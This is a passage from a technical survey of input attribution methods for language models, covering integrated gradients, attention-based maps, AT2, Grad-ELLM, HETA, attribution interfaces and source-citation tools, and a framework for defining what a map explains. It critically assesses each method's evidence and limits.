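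Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also require, for instance, that inputs with identical roles get equal scores and that an input the model ignores gets zero. They prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line always treats identical roles equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues note that methods that average over many paths include Shapley values, which also meet their requirements.

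Integrated gradients and Shapley values can agree on the museum example. Suppose the probability of "1931" is 0.1 + 0.8 × min(1, a + b), where a and b rise from 0 (the sentence is absent) to 1 (it is present). Integrated gradients raises a and b together, and the probability stops growing when both reach one half. Each sentence therefore gets 0.4, which is also its Shapley value. But if the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients from zero gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. The requirements that exclude plain gradients don't determine which of these two maps is right.

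Integrated gradients can still reveal behavior that a developer wouldn't guess. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for a number, but the map also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### What attention weights record

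The attention mechanism has many parallel units called heads, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them. For the token that the model is currently processing, each head computes a list of numbers called a query, q. For every token it can draw on, it computes a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ. The attention weight of token i depends on how well its key matches the query:

λᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

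Here d is the length of the lists, and the softmax turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ λᵢvᵢ. The weights are a natural choice for a heat map because the model already computes them as it generates text and they look like shares of importance.

An attention weight λᵢ is only one factor in the product λᵢvᵢ, so a head can put a large weight on a token whose value vᵢ is close to zero and move very little information. Later parts of the network may also discard what the head passes on. After the first layer, each position holds information about other words as well as its own. If "His" draws on "Dave" in layer 1, a later token that draws on "His" in layer 2 also gets information about "Dave", but the layer-2 weights show only the link to "His".

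Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to follow information through the layers. Rollout averages the heads in each layer to get a table of weights, A. It then assumes that each position takes half of its new content from attention and keeps half of what it had, and multiplies the tables together:

Rₗ = (½Aₗ + ½I) × Rₗ₋₁

Rₗ gives each word's share in each position after layer l. Rollout starts with R₀ = I, the table in which every position contains only its own content.

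For example, suppose a two-layer model has reached the word "include" in "His personal interests include". In layer 1, "His" puts all its attention on "Dave", and "include" puts all its attention on itself. In layer 2, "include" puts 0.8 of its attention on "His" and 0.2 on itself. A map of layer 2 alone would give "Dave" a weight of 0. Under rollout, "include" takes 0.4 from the position of "His", and half of that came from "Dave", so the final weights are 0.2 for "Dave", 0.2 for "His" and 0.6 for "include".

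Rollout corrects for the mixing of positions, but it treats all heads alike and ignores the size of the values. It also assumes an even split between old and new content.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of how little average attention can reveal. In the study, a language model was told not to use a particular word. When the model was strongly inclined to use it anyway, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The study calls attention a routing signal, which is not a direct measure of what the model does with the information. But these figures are averages over heads, so a few heads may have behaved differently in the two cases.

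### Is attention an explanation?

Before the debate about attention, researchers had found that convincing maps of images could have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers and drew the maps again. A map that depends on what a network has learned should change a great deal. Plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that draws crisp outlines of objects, produced much the same picture, rather like an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some maps again changed little.

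Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations, mainly on a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single layer of attention on top.

Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out about which words matter. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ was about 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means that, for two words picked at random, the two measures agree on which matters more about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On posts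 about hockey and baseball, τ between attention and gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed noticeably better with each other than with attention.

In a simpler network that processed each word separately before applying attention, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews. This fits the idea that attention maps go wrong partly because each position also carries information from its neighbours.

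For the second question, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and changed only its attention weights. In one scathing review, the network had put a large weight on "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. A map highlighting "waste" therefore looks like a good explanation even though the network would have made the same prediction with most of its attention on "was".

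Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the second argument. The parts of the network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so weights inserted from outside don't show what the network itself could have done. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the weights had to match only a single number, so they had enough freedom that their success was unsurprising. Several explanations of one prediction can also be valid at once, so finding a second doesn't refute the first.

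Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the networks needed attention at all. They made all the attention weights equal and compared F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, taking into account both missed cases and false alarms. On two news-sorting tasks, F1 fell by less than 0.01. These tasks can't be used to settle the argument because, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On hospital notes about diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

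They also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. It varied surprisingly little for short film-review sentences, but so much for some of the diabetes notes that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

Their most informative test gave the attention weights to a second, simpler network that saw each word without its neighbours. If the original weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared them with equal weights, with weights that the simple network learned for itself, and with weights from an "adversary", a complete network that they had trained to make the same predictions with attention as different as possible. The F1 scores were:

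| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were clearly more useful than the adversary's, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can be useful for a task even if a particular network didn't rely on it, so this test is weaker evidence of faithfulness. Jain and Wallace's correlation of about 0.3 with leave-one-out is more relevant to a reader who wants to know how the output would change without a passage, and Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't dispute it.

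Both papers studied small classifiers with one layer of attention. A modern language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and some may show much more reliably than others which parts of the prompt affected the output.

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

Average attention worked well for some models and badly for others in the ContextCite experiments. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that averaging mixes useful heads with useless ones. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a question about an American football match by saying that the kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those three numbers in the match report, while two heads in other layers put high weights on apparently unrelated words.

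Their method, AT2, uses ablations to learn how much each head should count, and then applies what it has learned to new prompts:

1. Collect 2,000 example prompts and have the model answer each one.
2. For each example, record how much attention every head paid to each context token while the model wrote the answer.
3. Hide about half of the context tokens at random, measure the probability of the original answer, and repeat this 32 times. AT2 hides tokens by blocking attention to them in every layer.
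4. Find one coefficient per head, so that the weighted attention to the tokens left visible predicts the measured probabilities as well as possible. As in ContextCite, the probabilities are first converted to logits.

The score of a source s in a new prompt is then

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h paid to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. Suppose there are two heads, with coefficients of 2 and 0.1. The first pays 0.3 of its attention to sentence X and 0.02 to sentence Y, and the second pays 0.05 to X and 0.6 to Y. Plain averaging gives X 0.175 and Y 0.31, so Y looks more important. AT2 gives X 0.605 and Y 0.10, because ablations have shown that the second head is a poor guide.

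Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite uses at least 32 runs for every answer, so AT2 requires less compute overall after about 2,000 answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed AT2 on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Computing its scores took less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of one backward pass, even when AT2 had to recompute the attention weights. This speed makes it practical for a busy service to attach a map to every answer, but only if the provider has access to the model's attention.

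The paper compared AT2 with average attention, with the gradient norm, and with per-example surrogates, which are linear formulas that ContextCite fits from scratch for each answer. It used Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three sets of questions about documents. As in the ContextCite paper, the tests measured the effect of removing the top-scoring sources (five here) and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat average attention and gradients throughout and roughly matched surrogates that used many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed badly.

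AT2 worked about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on examples from the task itself. This matters because a provider rarely knows in advance what users will ask. Coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to find which parts of that reasoning, and of any document in the prompt, influenced the final answer. They tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, using survey questions about global issues and reading questions that require some working out. Again, AT2 did better than attention and gradients, and about as well as surrogates with many ablations. A reader could use such a map to find which step in several pages of reasoning the conclusion depends on. But the map takes the reasoning as given, so it can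 give the prompt a low score even if the prompt shaped every step.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. Each Hotpot QA question needs two passages, which the dataset mixes with irrelevant ones. The model gave better answers when the prompt kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest than when it included them all. Selecting passages with AT2 also worked better than selecting them with average attention or with a surrogate based on 32 ablations.

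As with ContextCite, these tests favour a method built on ablations and can't show that removal is the right measure of influence. AT2's scores also contain less information than ContextCite's. AT2 trains its coefficients to maximise the correlation between predicted and measured effects, and a correlation ignores the overall size of the predictions. A dark passage therefore mattered more than the others in the same prompt, but may not have mattered much. In the pandas example, where the model may know the answer without the documentation, ContextCite should give the passage a weight near zero. AT2 may still colour it dark if the heads it weights heavily attended to it.

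### Grad-ELLM and HETA

Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients instead of learning from ablations. An attention weight shows how much of a token's value a head passed on, and a gradient shows whether that information raised the score of the next word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, multiply the two:

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ꜀ w꜀ λᵢ vᵢ꜀)

Here vᵢ꜀ is the c-th number in the value of token i, and w꜀ is the gradient of the next word's score with respect to the c-th number in the attention output. Grad-ELLM sums the results from several layers (32 by default). It also replaces the softmax with a gentler scaling, because the softmax tends to give nearly all the weight to a few tokens, leaving little for others that matched the query almost as well.

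When a model judged a film review negative, Grad-ELLM highlighted "very little positive", while raw attention highlighted only "positive". The maximum in the formula discards negative scores, so this kind of map cannot show that "Palm Coast" made hiking less likely.

Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on Llama and Mistral models, using corrected versions of two deletion measures. On Llama, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both. Random scores came second, ahead of integrated gradients and every other established method. On Mistral, random scores beat Grad-ELLM on one measure by 0.548 to 0.491. Huang and Chan suggest this is because Mistral relies less on a few key words. The measures may also favour maps that spread the colour widely, since random scores do that and Grad-ELLM's maps are denser than most. Until someone separates these explanations, a small lead over random scores is weak evidence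 for the method.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add information about curvature. Their score for token i is

Mᵢ × (0.5 × Sᵢ + 0.5 × Iᵢ)

where Mᵢ comes from a version of attention rollout that takes the size of the values into account and follows only paths that end at the word being explained. Sᵢ uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, to measure how quickly the slope changes near the token's embedding. Iᵢ measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word shift when the token is masked.

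Pramanik and colleagues argue that curvature can reveal an influence where the gradient is zero. This works at the bottom of a valley, where the curve is level but bends upwards on both sides. It doesn't work for 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, where the function is flat and its curvature is also zero. Curvature also helps little in their own example, a smooth curve that flattens out, because slope and curvature shrink together. In such cases HETA has to rely on masking, which is a form of leave-one-out. Because the formula multiplies by Mᵢ, a token with little attention flow gets a low score even if masking it changes the prediction a lot.

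HETA beat nine other methods in the paper's tests on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one of these tests, Pramanik and colleagues joined part of a story to a science passage, asked a question about the science, and subtracted the share of the score that fell on the story from the share that fell on the passage. The shares add up to 1, so the stated formula can't give a result above 1, yet the paper reports values of up to 5.10. This makes it hard to know how large HETA's advantage is. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA needs more time and memory than simpler methods and is less efficient on long texts.

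### A limit on complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for some tasks, a person who uses certain attribution scores to infer how a model behaves may do no better than guessing. These tasks include predicting how the output responds to small changes in the input and detecting whether the model relies on an irrelevant feature. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if, when one model's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, the first model's scores are the same weighted sum of the other two models' scores. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

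An example with one input shows why. Suppose two models both output 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 2. The first rises steadily by 0.25 per unit. The second climbs to 1 at x = 1, then falls, and is still falling at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score of x to be 0.5 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Because the scores are identical, they can't be used to tell the models apart. Linearity helps extend the argument to models with many inputs.

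The plain gradient distinguishes these models, because it is 0.25 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete. The gradient describes how the output changes close to the input, so it is the right tool for very small changes. Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, and in the earlier example it found a cause that the gradient missed.

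Someone who edits prompts usually wants to know how a change would affect the output. If a map gives "Palm Coast" a high score for "golf", a developer may want to know whether replacing it with "Miami" would make "golf" more or less likely. A complete and linear map gives no general guarantee about the effect of that replacement, because "Miami" is neither the original text nor the baseline.

The theorem doesn't imply that such maps fail on every model. Many real models may behave regularly enough for the scores to be a useful guide, but the scores alone can't show which ones do. The scores also still sum to the total difference from the baseline, as they do by definition. The theorem doesn't apply to leave-one-out, which isn't complete, but the museum example shows that leave-one-out can still produce poor maps.

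*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for features that tend to occur together. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features from such a pair. When they do, any ranking used for both models that places one feature above the other must be wrong about one of the models. The proof, verified in the proof-checking language Lean, still allows an accurate map of one particular model. But a map made for one version of a model may not hold for a retrained version, even if the two are equally accurate.

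Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. They found that running a model repeatedly on suitable inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods. For the question about Miami, one would run the model twice, once with Miami and once with another city, and compare the probabilities of "golf".

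## How interfaces turn scores and links into highlights

Sequence Salience, the Google tool from the quiche example, shows its heat map in the same window as a prompt editor, so a developer can test a hint from the map right away. Tenney and colleagues chose to compute the scores with the gradient norm and gradient times input because both are fast enough for interactive work.

### A debugging session

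*Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a Google tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, goes through the quiche case step by step. The developer enters the prompt, the model answers, and the developer chooses a text to explain. This is usually the model's answer, but it can be one the developer would have preferred. In that case, as Tenney and colleagues put it, the question changes from why the model wrote something to what would make the model write it. Clicking on part of the chosen text colours everything before it, including earlier parts of the answer.

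The tool starts with single words. Switching to paragraphs shows that the onion-soup example influenced the recommendation more than the other two worked examples did. Switching to sentences shows that the instruction on the first line, to analyse a menu item, had the most influence. The lines analysing each dish came next, and the one about the soup had the most influence among them.

When the developer corrects the slip in the soup example and reruns the prompt, the recommendation is right, but the heat map looks much the same. The map highlighted an influential part of the prompt but didn't show that it contained a mistake. The second run, rather than the map, is the evidence that the slip caused the bad advice.

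The map can also change while the answer stays much the same. Suppose the developer adds a rule that recommendations must be clear about dietary restrictions. If the rule comes before the worked examples, the map shows it as one of the strongest influences on the recommendation. If it comes after them, the colour spreads over the rule and all the analysis lines, yet the model gives much the same recommendation. This needn't be an error in the map, because a model can reach the same answer in different ways. But it does mean that a change in the map doesn't reliably indicate a change in the answer.

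In the tutorial's third case, a small model calculates a snack booth's earnings as $995 instead of $895. The colour is spread thinly over the earlier numbers, which the tutorial interprets as the model's uncertainty about which to use. Removing some calculator codes from the prompt concentrates the colour on the right numbers, but the model still gets the answer wrong. A map that highlights the right inputs is therefore no evidence that the model used them correctly.

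### Prompt components and prose descriptions

Developers often think of a prompt as a few parts, such as a role, an instruction and some examples. *PromptExp*, by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), lets them mark these components and colours each one by the sum of its token scores. As in Sequence Salience, the colours are meant to show how much each component affected the output.

One version of PromptExp applies integrated gradients to several tokens of the answer and averages the results. It also removes the generated prefix, the part of the answer already written, from the map. In one example, the prompt is "info about US basketball team" and the answer begins "referred to as Team USA". When the model writes "as", the words "referred" and "to" account for 0.33 of a total score of 1. PromptExp drops that share and rescales the rest, which raises "basketball" from 0.25 to 0.37. This is convenient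 for a developer, who can edit only the prompt. But the map for a word that depended almost entirely on the generated prefix would look just as dark as the map for a word determined by the prompt.

Another version masks each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the answer changes. Ten developers rated these maps, and in 42 of 50 cases they agreed that the map was reasonable and accurate. The average rating was 4.2 out of 5, but it fell to 3.5 for a prompt of 33 words, which is still very short for a prompt. One developer commented that long prompts have too many tokens to interpret. Another complained that the maps gave too much weight to words like "positive" and "negative" in the instruction. That weight may have been accurate, because the instruction allowed the model to answer only with one of those two words.

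An interface can also make a map easier to read by having a second model describe it. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) give Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that can read images, a picture of the heat map and a list of its strongest scores. Qwen writes a description in plain prose and splits it into separate claims. The software checks numerical claims directly against the attribution scores and uses Qwen to assess whether the vaguer ones are plausible. Between 87% and 92% of the claims passed, depending on the attribution method.

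Eidt and Feldhus call this pass rate faithfulness. It measures whether the prose agrees with the map, but the map may be wrong about the model. Some claims also go beyond the scores. In an example about the capital of France, the description says the word "The" sets a formal tone. The checker accepted this claim because the word's average score, 0.16, was above a threshold of 0.08. The scores don't measure tone, so the reader gets an explanation that Qwen made up and the checker approved.

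Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates. The students rated the heat map lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5, and in interviews they found heat maps confusing. They preferred displays they could explore, such as a three-dimensional plot comparing their prompt with known types of task. Yet they answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions about the displays correctly, with average scores ranging from 0.95 for novices to 1.00 for the most experienced.

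Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the prose helped close the gap between novices and experts. The evidence is weak, because the study had no comparison group without the prose and the students often relied on the facilitator for context. The scores were also very close to the maximum, perhaps because the questions were easy.

### Choices that change the colours

Before an interface can colour a sentence, it has to combine the scores of the tokens in it. Suppose a prompt contains a 40-token sentence that is irrelevant to the answer and a 5-token sentence that decides it. A gradient method gives each token of the long sentence a score of 0.01, which is just noise, and each token of the short one 0.07. Which sentence looks more important depends on the rule for combining them:

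| Rule for scoring a sentence | Irrelevant sentence | Decisive sentence | Darker sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of token scores | 0.40 | 0.35 | Irrelevant |
| Average token score | 0.01 | 0.07 | Decisive |
| Highest token score | 0.01 | 0.07 | Decisive |
| Sum, ignoring tokens below 0.02 | 0 | 0.35 | Decisive |

Sequence Salience and PromptExp both use sums. This makes sense with a complete method such as integrated gradients, because the sentence scores still add up to the total effect. But sums depend on where the text is divided. If a full stop split the long sentence in half, each half would score 0.20 and the decisive sentence would become the darkest. The gradient norm makes the problem worse because it is never negative, so noise in a long passage can only accumulate.

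Averages avoid that problem but can hide a short phrase in a long passage. If the five decisive tokens were part of a 100-token paragraph in which every other token scored zero, the paragraph's average would be 0.0035, lower than that of the irrelevant sentence. Taking the highest token score works in both cases, but a single odd token can darken a whole paragraph. Dong and colleagues used the highest token score, not the sum, when they tested whether adding "Give a short answer" to a prompt mattered as much as its score implied. Leave-one-out avoids the choice by removing whole sentences.

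Long passages also catch the eye because they cover more of the screen. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this but do not consider it a major problem, because in their informal trials the important passages were easy to spot and short items such as punctuation did not score high. That may not hold for other models and methods. In ELIA's example about France, the highest-scoring token in the prompt was a full stop.

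If an interface's colour scale gives the darkest shade to the highest score in each map, every map has a dark passage, even when nothing in the prompt made much difference. Two maps with separate scales can't be compared by eye, because the same shade may stand for 0.02 in one and 2 in the other. Sequence Salience has a slider for colour strength. It helps when the scores are spread thinly, but it can also make weak influences look strong, which a printed scale would guard against.

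Many displays, like Grad-ELLM's maps, have no colour for negative scores. For "hiking" in the Captum experiment, where all five pieces of the prompt scored below zero, such a map would be blank, as if the prompt had no effect. A map that ignores the sign would colour "Palm Coast" darkest, and a reader would probably conclude that living there suggests hiking, the opposite of what Miglani and colleagues found. Using different colours for positive and negative scores solves this if the method produces signed scores. Even then, adding up token scores can hide an effect, because a sentence with one token at 0.30 and another at −0.30 sums to zero and looks irrelevant.

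Cutting off small scores makes a map cleaner and removes the noise in the table, but it would also remove a real influence spread over many words. For example, the tone of a long, formal letter might affect the wording of a reply even though no single word in the letter scores above 0.01. ELIA's descriptions have a similar bias because Qwen receives a list of only the strongest scores.

### Links from a summary to its source

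A reader checking a summary may not need scores. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) places an AI-written summary of a medical note next to the note and shows the summary's claims in light blue. When the reader moves the pointer over a claim, both the claim and the matching passage in the note turn a deeper blue. The links also work in reverse, so pointing at a difficult passage in the note highlights the plainer wording in the summary. To keep the note readable, the interface hides these backlinks until the reader points at one or holds down the Option key, which reveals them all.

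The links come from three successive prompts to GPT-4, which is told first to write a short summary without jargon, then to split the summary into the smallest possible claims, and finally to match each claim to a passage in the note. Because GPT-4 does the matching after writing the summary, and nothing in the process measures what influenced the wording, the links can show that a passage supports a claim but not that GPT-4 drew on it to write the claim. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that the links do not necessarily reflect how the AI generated the summary, but in their abstract they describe the links as leading to the passages that "informed" it, which is a claim about cause.

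Doctors trained in clinical informatics checked 159 links from ten notes. They judged 129 (81%) completely correct and 12 incorrect. The other 18 had what the paper calls semantic issues, where the claim and the passage differed slightly in meaning. One linked "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", a condition that often but not always causes both.

Most of the incorrect links came from errors in the summary. These links can still help readers find evidence against a claim. One summary stated that a doctor had ordered tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the link led to a line in the note describing the condition as stable. If a claim has no link, GPT-4 may have invented it, though the matching step may also have missed a real source. For part of their reader experiment, Kambhamettu and colleagues had experts correct the summaries and links. This took 10 to 25 minutes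 for a typical summary of 150 words, and few services could do that for every answer.

Traceable Text links phrases chosen in advance. In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) let the reader select any part of an answer, from a single word to the whole text. They argue that a citation for a full sentence makes people read too much, since a sentence often contains several facts with different sources and the reader may want to check only one.

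In one example, an answer about genetically modified food includes the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". When the reader selects these words, LAQuer first rewrites them to make sense alone, replacing "They" with "consumers". It then searches for the shortest passages that support the rewritten fact. If the first step mistakenly replaced "They" with "food companies", the second would search for evidence for a claim that isn't in the answer.

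Hirsch and colleagues tried two ways of finding the passages. In the first, they ask a language model to copy them out. If the copied words don't match the source, the software looks for a close match and, failing that, repeats the request up to five times. If that also fails, it uses the citation for the whole sentence, or all the documents if there is no citation. In the second, they compare the model's internal representations of the answer and the source and pick the most similar passages. Although this method uses the model's internals, it doesn't establish cause, because two texts can have similar representations without one having led to the other. Hirsch and colleagues judge both methods by whether the passages support the answer. They report that LAQuer greatly shortens the text a reader has to check, but that finding the right passages remains difficult, particularly for the rewritten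 facts.

### Copilot in Word and Clarity

Microsoft (2026) listed citations among the September additions to Copilot in Word, its AI writing assistant. According to Office Watch's *Copilot in Word Now Cites Its Sources, Here's How to Use It* (2026), Microsoft promises that responses will cite relevant web pages and "work content", which includes an organisation's files, emails and meeting notes. In early October, the feature had not yet appeared on any of Office Watch's test machines, where Copilot added citations only on request and as ordinary text instead of footnotes. Microsoft had earlier planned a similar feature for July 2025, which would cite the documents Copilot drafts from in the web version of Word (*Referenced sources are cited in drafted content*, 2024).

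These citations can help a reader check whether a source supports the answer, but even that isn't guaranteed. Office Watch warns that a source may be out of date or not contain what Copilot attributes to it, and that a link to a work file may lead to an old draft. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft gave Copilot in Word something AI desperately needs*, suggests that citations make it easier to verify where an answer came from, but a citation alone can't establish that.

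Microsoft also plans links to the relevant part of a source, so that readers would not have to search a long file. *Deep citations in Copilot* (2025), an entry in its roadmap, describes the links as a quick way to verify results and says they will start with Word and PowerPoint files. These links, too, would show only which part of a source supports the output. By October 2026, Microsoft had moved the general release from June to November.

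In June 2026, Guide Labs opened Clarity, a chatbot that runs on its Steerling-8B model, to invited users. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), the company's launch post, calls it the first inherently interpretable AI platform and lists the inability to trace output back to the input among the problems it fixes. But the post also lists input attribution, which would link an answer to the most relevant parts of the prompt, among the features due in the coming months, so Clarity had no map from prompt to output at launch.

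When a user clicks on a chunk of an answer in Clarity, a panel shows the concepts that, according to Plant and Guo, the model used to write it. For an answer about African fauna, one of these is "Wildlife". Users can partly test this causal claim by strengthening or suppressing a concept. In the company's demonstration, the model's description of a computer scientist was heavily male but became gender-neutral when the user suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". This is evidence that the concept affects the output, but one example doesn't establish that the panel lists the most important concepts for each chunk.

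The panel also shows the pieces of training data most similar to the selected chunk. Guide Labs calls this training data attribution, but similarity alone doesn't establish that the model learned the content from those texts or that the texts support what it wrote.

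## Theory: what a score means when text is generated step by step

PromptExp raised the score of "basketball" from 0.25 to 0.37 by dropping the generated prefix from its map, while the model, prompt and answer stayed the same. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, and a user can't tell from the colours which one the map shows. Nguyen, a researcher at Guide Labs, argues that all maps of generated text have this problem. Because a language model takes each token it generates as input for later ones, "explaining the output" can mean several things.

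### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that a map should come with a statement of five choices, which together make up its Attribution Contract. Their initials spell SCOPE:

1. Score: the number that the method explains, such as a token's probability, its log-probability, or the raw score that the model converts into a probability.
2. Conditioning: whatever stays fixed while the method varies the rest.
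3. Output: the token or span to explain.
4. Process: how the model generates text, for example one token at a time.
5. Eligible features: the parts of the input that may receive credit.

The model still processes text that is held fixed, but integrated gradients gives that text a score of exactly zero because it keeps the text at its real value all the way from the baseline to the input.

In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." and integrated gradients produces three different maps. The first explains "noir" and gives credit to both the prompt and the generated prefix. Most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", since those words make a masculine adjective likely to come next. The second also explains "noir" but holds "Le chien est" fixed, and the credit shifts to "black". The third explains the whole French sentence and gives credit only to the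 prompt, so "dog" should count too. Someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the second map and would learn little from the first.

These choices are implicit in existing tools. ContextCite explains the probability of a generated passage and credits only the context. Inseq usually explains a single token and includes the generated prefix, which is why the Dutch word *leraar* could outscore the English "teacher". Two such tools can therefore disagree about the same answer and both be right. Nguyen adds that a test of a map must alter only the text that could receive credit and measure the score that the map explains.

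Diffusion language models add further choices because they start with a row of blanks and fill it in over many rounds, instead of writing from left to right. When such a model completes "The capital of France is", a researcher can map the prompt to the half-finished text after a certain round or to the final "Paris". The researcher can also score the rounds themselves by disturbing one, letting the model finish and measuring how much less likely "Paris" has become. Colouring the prompt can't show these scores, because they belong to rounds rather than to words in the prompt.

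### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that isn't in it. A developer makes a map for the invented word that can credit both the document and the summary written so far. Most of the credit goes to the preceding words of the summary, so the developer concludes that the document had nothing to do with the mistake. Nguyen calls this error the self-attribution fallacy. The map correctly shows which words helped predict the next one, but to measure the document's influence, the developer must hold the written part of the summary fixed and credit only the document. The first map can lead the developer to change how the model chooses its words, and the second to change a passage in the document.

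To measure how much credit a model's own words can take, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. No answer was longer than 16 tokens. Ignoring the signs of the scores, the credit divided like this:

| Part of the input | Average share of the credit |
|---|---|
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
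| System prompt (general instructions) | 10% |
| Template tokens (markers that separate the turns of a chat) | 36% |

Even in these short answers, the model's own words took more credit than the question.

The template tokens received the largest share of the score, although they have no content. Much of that share fell on the marker that opens the text, which is known to attract attention whatever the text is about. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' written reasoning, where the highest-scoring tokens were mostly spaces, punctuation and words from the question, rather than words such as "Analyze" that a person might expect to matter. The paper suggests that the model may route real information through these tokens. If so, an interface that hides them to make its map tidier would also hide part of the model's computation.

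Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens. Holding the generated prefix fixed gave a ranking that correlated at 0.63 with the original, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. Changing the score mattered at least as much:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
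| Raw score and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the choice between a probability and its logarithm as the score matters because integrated gradients averages over many points between the baseline and the input. With probability, the points where the output token is already likely count for more, which changes the ranking of the input tokens. A plain gradient map would rank them identically with either score, because the two gradients differ only by a constant factor at any single point. Few users would realize that choosing between a probability and its logarithm changes what is being explained.

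### When the scores don't add up

Integrated gradients is supposed to be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the change in output, but on OLMoE they often don't. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline towards the input, the router may switch to different experts, which can make the output jump. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 0.2, jumps to 0.5 when the router switches, and then climbs to 0.6. The scores account for only 0.3 of the total rise of 0.6, because they are calculated from slopes and a jump has no slope.

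Nguyen found that the typical gap was 121% of the change in output with 50 points on the line and 47% with 200, so a developer who used more points wouldn't see the steady improvement that the theory predicts. At 200 points, the gap fell to 17% when Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input.

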